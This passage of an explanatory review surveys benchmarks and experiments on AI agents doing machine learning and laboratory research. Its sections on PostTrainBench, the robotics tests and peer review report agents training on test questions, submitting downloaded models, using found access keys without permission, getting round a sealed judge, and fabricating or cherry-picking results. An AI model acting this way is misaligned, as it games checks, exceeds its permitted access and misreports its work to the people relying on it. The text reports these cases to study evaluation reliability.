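New seeds do not remove every kind of luck. If the agent scores all its changes on the same validation data, it may choose one that happens to suit those examples, and the advantage will reappear in every re-run. Detecting this requires a *held-out test* on data that played no part in any of the agent's decisions, and the test stops working if anyone uses it to choose between versions. In FML-bench, the agents saw only validation scores, and the benchmark tested the best version once at the end. The improvements on validation and test data differed by 0.025 to 0.045 on average, depending on the system.

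Some gains from such loops do hold up under this test. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents built programs for aligning text with recordings of Quran recitation. The best program did about ten times better on held-out data than one people had refined over months, and has replaced it in the application. AdaptiveSearch has not been tested in an equivalent way. Zou and colleagues designed it after seeing how the other systems did on the 18 tasks, then evaluated it on those same tasks.

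### Experiments on physical equipment

Laboratory experiments follow the same steps, but someone has to supply the chemicals, and a failed run may waste them. Their conclusions are also harder for others to check. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* notes that the A-Lab in Berkeley reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. The *Nature* paper was later corrected after outside researchers questioned its claims.

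AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, following a preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*. Its agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the procedure, write the code that operates the instruments, and analyze the results to adjust the next attempt. The model receives a description in ordinary language of what each instrument can do and how to call it, much like the tool descriptions in a coding agent. According to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, the system wrote digital data into DNA, stored the DNA, read it back and recovered the data exactly, after 11,382 hardware operations.

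People still restock the reagents and maintain the machines, as 中村 (2026) notes in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, and the result covers particular experiments on equipment prepared for them. The storage run is impressive evidence that an agent system can coordinate more than 20 kinds of instrument through a long procedure. It provides little evidence about testing hypotheses, because the aim was to get the data back, not to decide between rival answers.

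*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a full test of a hypothesis. The researchers worked with defects in diamond whose spins respond to microwave pulses and can be read from the light the defects give off. Several agents, built on GPT and Claude models, had separate roles. An agent acting as principal investigator rejected 75 proposed research questions over about 30 hours before choosing one. It asked how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the spins' average response to any sequence of up to L pulses, when each spin responds slightly differently. It derived the answer L² + 1, which is 10 for three pulses.

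The first design would have used these measurements to predict four others. The investigator agent rejected it because ordinary interpolation could have predicted the same values, so a correct prediction would not have favoured the new law. In the revised design, the law predicted a clear difference among the four measurements, while two interpolation methods predicted none. The agent set the accuracy criteria before the measurements began. It also required controls, including a check that shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount left the signal unchanged.

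The first main run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed the phase controls, so the investigator agent ruled it inconclusive. Another agent found that the reference signal had drifted up by 7.6% over the morning and jumped a further 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the room lights. Two measurement programs had taken ten-minute turns, so the drift affected them differently. Switching between them every 30 seconds did not fix the problem, but alternating the phases within one program did.

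The agents then ran a new six-hour experiment under the original criteria, and it met all of them. The difference was 40.0 ± 0.4 in the paper's units. The law predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and the interpolation methods predicted zero. The earlier run had already met its targets, so an agent trying only to raise a score would have had no reason to repeat it.

Mansouri and colleagues still did a considerable share of the work. They built the apparatus, described its capabilities to the agents, wrote each role's instructions and evaluation criteria, and set the safety limits. They have released the software but not the prompts used in the study, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the agents' caution came from their instructions. The law also follows mathematically from a standard model of the spins if each spin's errors stay constant during a sequence, so the experiment mainly tested whether that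 model fit this apparatus well enough. The interpolation methods were fairly weak baselines for comparison.

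## Tests of experiment-running with automatic scoring

The diamond experiment happened once, on one apparatus, so it doesn't show whether another agent would have done better. To compare agents with each other and with people, researchers give them all the same task under the same conditions and use a program to score the results. This works best when the goal is a number, so most of these tests measure how well an agent raises a score, and only a few measure how well it tests a hypothesis.

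### The parts of a test

*AutoLab* (2026), a collection of research and engineering tasks, has a typical design. Each task consists of an instruction, an environment with starting code, a verifier, a reference solution and a time limit. The agent reads, changes and runs the code repeatedly until time runs out, and then the verifier measures the result. The agent never sees the reference solution, which was written by a person and sets the scoring scale.

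The time allowed limits what kind of experiment an agent can run. Some tasks in *AutoLab* use small models and short training runs so that an agent can complete several rounds. The 15-run version of the warm-up experiment would take 90 hours on one machine, far more than the 8, 10 or 24 hours that several of the tests below allow per attempt.

Tasks also produce results in different units, such as seconds or loss, so designers often convert them to a common scale:

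normalised score = (s − s_start) / (s_ref − s_start)

Here s is the agent's result, s_start is the starting code's result and s_ref is the reference solution's result. An agent that matches the starting code scores 0, and one that matches the reference solution scores 1. Scores can exceed 1, and they are negative if the agent does worse than the starting code.

### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which researchers at METR released in 2024, has seven machine learning tasks with a score of this kind. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) summarises the tasks' goal as lowering either a loss or a running time. In one task, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model and must make the script run faster.

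RE-Bench has an unusually large human comparison. According to a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per task. The experts worked in the same environments as the agents, and the two groups are compared over the same total time.

In the original results, agents did better than people with a total time budget of two hours, and people did better with longer budgets. This is probably partly because people need much of the first two hours to read the code and understand the problem, while an agent can start editing within minutes. The longest comparison was at 32 hours, where, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the human result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. An expert who could have kept building on one solution for all 32 hours might have done better.

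These results are now out of date. The newest scores come from Google, which uses RE-Bench in its safety tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published in February, reports average scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in a mode that spends more computation on reasoning. Both models did better on average than the reference solutions, but this doesn't mean they did better than the 61 experts, because a reference solution is a single piece of work and an expert's attempt can score above or below it. The earlier tests of Gemini 3 Pro, described in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. Models released since February may well score higher.

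A normalised score also depends on how the designers measure progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of the fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, while the reference solution takes 94. The formula above gives it a score of 1.23 if s is the time in seconds, and 1.60 if s is the logarithm of the time. Google DeepMind describes the same result as double the human baseline, which matches the ratio of 94 to 47. Since one result can produce three different figures, a small difference between two averages on such a scale shouldn't carry much weight.

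### Best of k

For the 32-hour budget, Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 separate two-hour attempts at each task, rather than one 32-hour run, and counted only the best attempt. To estimate this score, Google made 24 runs, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and took the highest score in each sample. This method is called *best-of-k*, here with k = 16.

Counting only the best of several attempts can greatly raise an agent's score. Suppose an agent scores 1 in one attempt out of ten and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.1. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, so its expected best score is 0.81, even though the agent is no better at the task.

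The human score at 32 hours comes from the same method with k = 4. If the attempts on both sides had the same average and the same normally distributed spread, the best of 16 would still be about 0.74 standard deviations higher than the best of four, according to the earlier formula for the best of n useless changes. Real attempts differ because each human one lasts four times as long. But the original study also let agents split their time into many short runs, so best-of-k can't explain why people led at longer budgets and, if anything, made their lead smaller.

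Counting only the best attempt is fair if someone could have picked it out. A user could run 16 agents overnight, time the 16 scripts and keep the fastest. A script that finishes in 47 seconds will do so again, whereas the best of 20 useless changes would lose its advantage in a new run. In RE-Bench's Scaling Law Experiment task, the agent can't see its score and so can't choose its best attempt. For that task, Google uses the average score of all attempts.

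Splitting a fixed amount of time into several short attempts helps some models and hurts others. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that write programs to control robots. On the hardest group of simulated tasks, the agent had either one two-hour session or three 40-minute sessions, of which only the best counted. GPT-5.6 Sol typically had its first success after 21 minutes, and it scored 1.6 percentage points higher with the three short sessions. Claude Opus 5 needed about an hour and Kimi K3 nearly an hour and a half. For these two and another model that was slow to reach a first success, splitting the time lowered the score by between 5 and 24 points. Kimi K3 submitted a program in only 10% of its short sessions, compared with 68% of its long ones. A test with short attempts can therefore underrate models that take longer to get a first version working.

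### MLE-bench and the problem of public answers

Kaggle is a website where companies and researchers post data sets and people compete to make the best predictions. In *MLE-bench* (2024), Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into a test for agents. The agent receives the description and the training data, trains its own models, and submits predictions for examples whose answers it doesn't have. A program scores the predictions and compares the score with the competition's final leaderboard. The main result is the share of attempts that score well enough for a medal, which in a competition with over a thousand teams means the top 10%.

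Unlike RE-Bench, this test gives the agent no starting solution and no score along the way. A checking tool reports only whether the submission file has a valid format, so the agent has to hold back some of its training data to measure its own progress. The test therefore covers the whole process of machine learning engineering, from preparing data to managing long training runs. Zou and colleagues, who built FML-bench, object that this emphasis on data handling and submission formats may draw attention away from understanding machine learning itself.

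The best agent in 2024 was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in the AIDE harness described earlier. With 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition, it earned a medal in 16.9% of attempts. To see what repeated attempts add, Chan and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts wins a medal:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts at a competition, c is the number of those that won a medal, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 3 of 16 attempts won a medal, pass@1 is 19% and pass@8 is 90%.

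o1-preview won a medal in at least one of eight attempts (pass@8) in 34.1% of competitions on average. If every competition had been equally hard, with a 16.9% chance of a medal per attempt, eight attempts would have produced a medal in 77% of them. The actual figure is less than half that, so the agent must have won most of its medals in a minority of competitions, and further attempts hardly helped on the others. A user would also get less than 34.1% in practice, because they would have no score to identify which of the eight files would win a medal.

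Extra attempts helped GPT-4o more than extra time. It won medals in 8.7% of 24-hour attempts and 11.8% of 100-hour attempts. Given six separate 24-hour attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 17.0% of competitions.

The harness made an even larger difference. GPT-4o scored 8.7% in AIDE, but only 4.4% and 0.8% in two general-purpose harnesses. Chan and colleagues found that agents in those two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions told them to use the full day. AIDE keeps prompting the model to improve its work until the time is up. Hardware made little difference, as GPT-4o did about as well with no graphics processor as with one or two. In the logs the researchers read, it never tried to use the second.

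A weakness specific to this test is that winning solutions to old Kaggle competitions are all over the internet. A model may have read them in training, a problem known as *contamination*. Chan and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 could recite several rows of one well-known Kaggle data set, about the passengers of the *Titanic*, after seeing the first few. They took several precautions:

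- Where Kaggle had not released the original test data, they made a new test set, usually from a tenth of the public training data.
- The agent may not write predictions from its own knowledge. They have to come from a model it trained, and another language model reads the logs for violations.
- A plagiarism detector compares the agent's code with the 50 most relevant public solutions and disqualifies attempts that are more than 60% similar.

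Chan and colleagues also tested for contamination directly. GPT-4o did no better on competitions when it gave higher probabilities to the text of their web pages, a possible sign of familiarity. When they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, its medal rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.5% for the originals. This is good evidence that familiarity with the competitions didn't raise GPT-4o's scores, though a model could still have picked up a general strategy from its training data, such as which type of network won. Chan and colleagues don't claim that the finding holds for later models, which may have seen more of this material.

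Developers now also train models on such tasks. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, and *MLExpert* (2026) trains on a collection with anything that overlaps with MLE-bench removed. Removing the overlap addresses memorisation, but a lot of practice on Kaggle-like problems may still improve a model's performance on MLE-bench much more than on research that looks different.

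Recent papers mostly use MLE-Bench Lite, a subset of 22 competitions. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes one graphics processor and 24 hours per task as the standard setting. *MLExpert* includes newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and it lists results from its own harness separately from those from general coding harnesses. The spread of GPT-4o's scores makes this separation necessary. The 16.9% from 2024 is not a baseline for these figures because it comes from all 75 competitions and a different harness.

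### Reproducing published work

In some tests, an agent has to repeat published research. In CORE-Bench, it receives a study's code and data and has to reproduce the results. The question, the design and most of the programming are already done, so the test measures only whether the agent can get the experiment to run and read its output correctly. In PaperBench, the agent has to replicate a leading machine learning paper from scratch, without its code, using one graphics processor and 24 hours in the standard setting. This also tests programming and the management of long runs, but the question and usually the design still come from the paper.

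Writing code that runs is much easier than writing code that gets the right result. Zhang and colleagues describe ScienceAgentBench, in which a model writes programs for 102 scientific data tasks. One configuration of Claude wrote a program that ran in 92.2% of the tasks, but did the task correctly in only 32.4%, even though the researchers kept the best of three attempts.

Contamination is harder to deal with in tests based on published papers than in tests based on Kaggle competitions. An agent that has memorized a paper's main result can report the right number even when its experiment failed, so a matching number is weak evidence unless someone also checks that the agent's own run produced it.

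### PostTrainBench and the agents that cheated

Post-training is the training that follows pre-training and turns a model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can do it. The agent receives a small base model, a target benchmark such as a set of maths problems, a program that scores the model on it, and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), the agent has to find the training data, choose the training method, train the model and improve on the result. The agent therefore makes more of the design decisions than it does in RE-Bench.

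In the original results from March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the assistants that the base models' own developers had made from them. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer figures for one base model, Qwen3-4B. These are some of its scores in per cent:

| Who did the post-training | Tool calls (BFCL) | Open-ended answers (ArenaHard) | School maths (GSM8K) | Weighted average of seven benchmarks |
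|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 21.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.0 | 8.0 | 64.0 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 0.0 | 28.5 | 76.4 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 47.0 | 37.2 | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 93.5 | 13.6 | 75.0 | 36.5 |
| The model's developer | 84.0 | 49.2 | 82.2 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the official assistant. The March figures also average over other base models, so the rise from 23.2% to 36.5% is not a clean measure of progress.

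The scores on individual benchmarks are more informative than the average. The model that GPT-5.6 Sol trained was better at tool calls than the official one and far worse at open-ended answers. Tool calls have a rigid format, which a short training run can probably teach, while answering all sorts of questions well takes much more varied data. The agent also had the advantage of training its model for one benchmark at a time, whereas the official assistant has to be good at everything at once. But the official assistant's developers had far more than ten hours on one processor.

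*PostTrainBench* reports that some agents in the original study took easier routes to a high score. They trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished assistant instead of training one, or generated training data with another model, without permission, using access keys they had found. An agent that downloaded and submitted the official version of Qwen3-4B would score 44.8% on this table, more than any agent listed. A verifier that measures only the final model can't detect that the agent did no training.

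*Verifier exploitation* of this kind is a particular danger in tests with a continuous score. *AutoLab* notes that such tests offer many more openings for shortcuts than tests in which the agent repairs code, and it requires every task to resist such tricks. A common defence is to separate the agent from the scoring. In their robotics tests, Wang and colleagues freeze the agent's program when its time is up and pass it to a judge that is sealed off from the agent. The judge holds the test cases and ignores any success the program reports. Agents still found ways around the seal, for example by reading the shapes of objects from files that the simulator needs. Separation also wouldn't catch an agent that downloads a finished assistant, because its score is genuine. To catch that, somebody has to read the logs or have another model read them as in MLE-bench.

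### New methods or better tuning

An agent can do well on all of the tests above by applying known techniques carefully, but MLS-Bench is harder. Each of its 140 tasks, drawn from 12 areas of machine learning, requires an improvement to a method that should carry over to other settings, not just a higher score on one data set. The agent may change only a narrow part of the existing system (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*), which rules out some of the easier ways to gain, such as training a bigger model. The verifier compares the result with those of human experts.

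*MLS-Bench* (2026) finds agents noticeably better at engineering-style tuning than at producing new methods that hold up in controlled tests. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It gave four agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight graphics processors and 12 hours to improve on published results in 25 scientific tasks. The agents mostly used the same general machine learning tricks and rarely tried anything specific to the scientific problem. Both papers tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

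Judging how new an idea is can't replace running the experiment. Zhang and colleagues report that in another test, MLRC-Bench, novelty ratings had a correlation of −0.06 with how well the ideas worked. The ratings may still have been accurate about novelty, since new ideas often fail.

### What the agent gets to decide

In most of these tests, the designers have already chosen the experiment's question and what counts as success. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of research. An agent can't work by raising a score when it has to choose which hypotheses to consider, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and start over.

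Wan and Zhu (2026), in *TwinLab-Bench*, published in November, try to test some of this while keeping the scoring automatic. The table compares their test with the others:

| Test | What the designers supply | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Goal, starting code, usually a visible score | Find improvements, program and run them, keep the best |
| MLE-bench | Goal, data, measure of success | Build a solution from nothing and check its own progress |
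| CORE-Bench | Question, design, code, data | Get the code running and report the results |
| PaperBench | Question and design, in the form of a paper | Write the code and run the experiments |
| PostTrainBench | Base model, target benchmark, scoring program | Find data, choose a method, train, revise |
| MLS-Bench | A working system, a measure of success, a small part to change | Devise a better method and program it |
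| TwinLab-Bench | A laboratory's records so far, a problem, a list of procedures | Propose explanations, design experiments, draw a conclusion |

### TwinLab-Bench

Each of the 52 tasks in TwinLab-Bench comes from the records of real research, such as a published paper or an open laboratory notebook. Wan and Zhu choose a point in the record where the laboratory had an unsolved problem. The agent receives the data, notes and interim conclusions up to that point. The hidden answer is what the laboratory found afterwards. In one task, the apparent protein reading comes from soap in the buffer solution, not from the cells.

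The agent describes each experiment it wants in ordinary language, including the materials, settings, order of steps and number of repeats. A second agent simulates the laboratory. It looks up the result if the real laboratory made that measurement. Otherwise it runs a *calculator*, a program that Wan and Zhu wrote for the task, for example by fitting a physical model to the laboratory's data. It adds realistic noise and tracks which samples have been used up. Every request uses part of a budget, which for most tasks is one to three times what an expert's route to the answer would use.

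Wan and Zhu compared this machinery with asking a language model to generate the results directly, using requests that real laboratories had made. When the model had only the task description, its results deviated from the record in 41% of cases. The rate was 14% when the model was given the raw records, and 2% for the agent with calculators.

At the end, the agent submits a report, and a third agent scores it against the hidden answer. Some points are for the right conclusion and others for reaching it through evidence gathered during the run, so a lucky guess about the soap would earn only partial credit. If the report misses anything marked as essential, the whole run scores 0. With this scoring method, answers don't have to be numbers. In some tasks, the correct conclusion is that the budget is too small to decide.

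Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2. The other configurations scored between 5.4 and 31.7. When Wan and Zhu replayed the expert's route for each task, it averaged 97.8. This shows that the tasks can be solved within the simulation, but it is not a human score like those in RE-Bench, because the route comes from a record whose outcome was already known and nobody tested human scientists with the same notes and budget.

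Opus 5.5's most common error of judgement was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. The investigator agent in the diamond experiment avoided this error when it rejected its first design.

A test with written answers has its own form of contamination, because an agent may be able to guess the answer from the question. Zhang and colleagues give an example from DiscoveryBench, which scores hypotheses about data sets, where a Llama 3 model scored 12.1 when it could analyse the data and 11.5 when it had no data. TwinLab-Bench does much better on this check, since Opus 5.5 passed no tasks without a budget for experiments. The agent can search the web, but the software blocks the source of the task. Wan and Zhu also report nine attempts to exploit the simulated laboratory, all of which the software stopped.

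One language-model agent simulates the laboratory and another judges the reports. Other tests use a simple program for these jobs, and both agents can be wrong. Two different judges agreed on whether a report passed in 19 of 20 runs. The simulated laboratory is harder to check because it has to answer requests that nobody made in real life. About three quarters of its results came from the record or from calculators calibrated on the real laboratory's data. On six tasks, Wan and Zhu replaced the assumptions behind the more distant extrapolations with other plausible ones, and most of the tested agents' conclusions stayed the same.

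The agent in TwinLab-Bench designs its own experiments but never handles an instrument. It is given a problem that a real laboratory had already found worth solving.

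## Tests of open-ended research

A test with a fixed score leaves the agent few of the decisions a researcher has to make. If the score depends only on how well the agent sets the warm-up of one small model, an agent that suspects batch size matters more gains nothing by testing that idea.

Someone writing a real paper on warm-up also has to decide whether the claim needs tests on one model size or three, and readers may disagree with the choice. An agent working toward a fixed score can tell that it is stuck when the score stops improving. If there is no fixed score, a failed experiment can mean that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too weak to show the effect, and the agent has to judge which before deciding whether to start over.

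The hidden answers in TwinLab-Bench avoid some of these problems, but they exist only for questions that somebody has already answered. A competent reader has to judge work on an open question, and the results depend a lot on who that reader is.

### Shadow evaluations

In mid-2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet public. The paper's authors then graded the agents' answers as they would a conference submission. In such a *shadow evaluation*, the agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

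The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences. The first, "Personas", examines whether one can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The second, "TabPFN", is about models that make predictions from tables of data. The models' accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples they received. The task was to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy falls, and to show why it suits this kind of model in particular.

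Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, additional credit for graphics processors, a Linux machine and access to the open web. It could start subagents, which are copies of the model with their own context windows. One subagent saw only the finished PDF and reviewed it as a NeurIPS referee would, and the agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

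Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that the authors would rate a paper "weak accept" or better. Their median estimate was 30%. The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

The engineering went much better than the collaborators had predicted. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem except the harness bug, whereas nearly all the collaborators had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. When four rented machines kept crashing in the TabPFN run, the agent traced the fault to a missing directory and repaired it.

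Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the Personas paper, also found one of its results interesting. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

### Five ways the agents failed

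Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found five recurring failures. One was that the agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. The Personas agent chose five traits to study (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason, and measured them mainly by counting words from a list. If a model trains on formal text and the test then counts formal words, the agent's control over the trait may look better than it is. The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, mostly on artificially altered data, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded this paper, called that "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

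The agents also found few creative ways to proceed when an idea failed. The review subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders did later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses in the Personas run "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Kirgis's co-authors disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning or attachment to an early conclusion.

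The agents rarely backtracked far enough. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been looking for could not exist. It could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it hardly ever did this, although it routinely used subagents for other jobs. The task required a paper and offered no way to report failure, which may have encouraged the negative result.

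The agents also managed time and money poorly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credit unspent. With seven hours still to go, one agent announced that it was finished, although its review subagent had just turned the paper down once more. The agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment, and often did, but they made little use of the information, like the chat models that ignored timestamps in Cheng and colleagues' study. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents, having learned from human writing, don't recognise how much they can do in a few hours.

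Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. The main text was limited to nine pages, but both papers ran onto a tenth, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one agent used its credit. Both agents acknowledged the rules about exploration early in the run but ignored them later.

An earlier system had some of the same problems. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a system built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code that failed on three of four research ideas, and lists degraded memory and poor scientific taste among the causes. But its agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures, whereas the Opus 4.8 agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. For example, the Personas agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison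 overturned its paper's main claim.

### How far the result carries

A poor harness can make a good model look bad, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent made better use of real data, registered its hypotheses before testing them, and reported a negative finding honestly. But its experiments were again too small, it made no new contribution, and its draft had misformatted figures and no appendices.

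Its mistake with money was the opposite of the earlier one. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It used most of the credit to try out hypotheses and had little left when it finally began a larger test.

The evidence still comes from only two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. This can matter, as in Africa's review, where he remarked in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Both graders are co-authors of the evaluation, and some members of its core team disclose that they publicly hold that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon.

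These biases probably don't explain the rejections. Hand-picking traits and drawing a conclusion from a few failed attempts are faults whichever approach the reader prefers. The review subagent, which had no paper of its own to defend, also rejected every draft. This is only modest support, because the subagent never reviewed a good paper and might have rejected one too.

The lack of a human comparison limits the result more. A skilled researcher given six days might also fail to write a NeurIPS paper, and the original research took months and used far more computing time. But the agents stopped with much of their budget unused, so a shortage of time was hardly their main problem.

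These runs did not include Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. Until then, the rejections are evidence only about two models from the first half or middle of 2026.

### Peer review as a test

Anonymous reviewers have no rival answer to defend and, in principle, don't know who wrote the paper. The best-known successes of AI systems as researchers come from this kind of review. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts by AI Scientist-v2 for double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR, another large machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it by prior agreement.

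In the same year, the company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The main proceedings have a higher bar than a workshop, but people helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the referees. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes a third system, Carl, from the Autoscience Institute. Reviewers accepted three of its four papers, which had involved "varying levels of human input".

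Acceptance is a noisy signal of quality even for human work. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

These two figures imply that each committee accepted about 25% of the papers. Papers that only the first committee accepted made up half of the disagreements, or 12.5% of all papers, and half of that committee's acceptances. Two committees that each picked 25% of the papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of them. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that.

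A developer can also benefit from this noise by submitting many papers, for the same reason that counting only the best of 16 attempts raises an agent's score. Generating another paper costs very little, and the public may hear only about the ones that are accepted. Sakana is known to have submitted three manuscripts and had one accepted, but that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

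People can also select outputs before submission. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, notes that in demonstrations such as The AI Scientist, people chose the research area and which outputs to show. Fujimura instead let a coding agent formulate its own question and reported all five final runs. Each run used only a laptop and no research input from people, and produced a revised paper whose results others can recompute. AI reviewers, who read only the papers, judged them at or near workshop level. People still had some influence, because changing the one or two sentences that set the research area coincided with large changes in the questions.

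Reviewers who see only the paper can also miss misconduct. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues tested AI Scientist-v2 and another system, Agent Laboratory. When experiments went badly, the systems sometimes fabricated results, or ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah said it took "a lot of sleuthing" to find this. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code of their own runs and found no such deception in the papers. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

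Reviewers can sometimes tell which ideas came from AI even when the review is blind. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), human reviewers judged research ideas from agents and people. They identified about 86% of the agents' ideas as AI-generated, but also mislabeled about 39% of the human ideas as AI-generated. The agents' ideas scored about 11 points lower overall, on a scale where human ideas averaged about 50. Some of that gap could reflect prejudice against text that looks machine-written.

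### Agent alphaXiv

In a much larger experiment, 936 agents published 936 studies over 12 weeks, from August to November 2026. The studies appeared on alphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints, which are papers no journal has reviewed yet. According to Times Higher Education, people selected broad themes, such as language-model post-training, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Each agent typically led one study and exchanged criticism, scripts and protocols with others in chat rooms the agents had created.

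Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints, without being told which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, a Russian news report, gives the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
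| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The novelty scores differ by less than half a point. Yet the study also found that 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. If both findings are right, the judges' novelty scores barely reflect a very large difference. This is a reason to be cautious about the two-point lead on rigour, which came from the same judges.

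Another reason is the study's finding that, when evaluation relied on the text alone, agents often exaggerated what a null result showed and overlooked errors in experimental code. In the final week, one laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers ran the code as well as reading the paper, and found flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

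The results in human papers can't always be reproduced either. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a check of papers that ICML, another leading machine learning conference, had chosen for oral presentation in 2026. Among the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, AI agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80% of the claims in eight. Some of these failures may be the agents' own, so the figures do not measure how many of the papers are wrong. But they do mean that flaws in the agents' code are not proof that agents are less careful than people.

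### What "rigour" meant in the two studies

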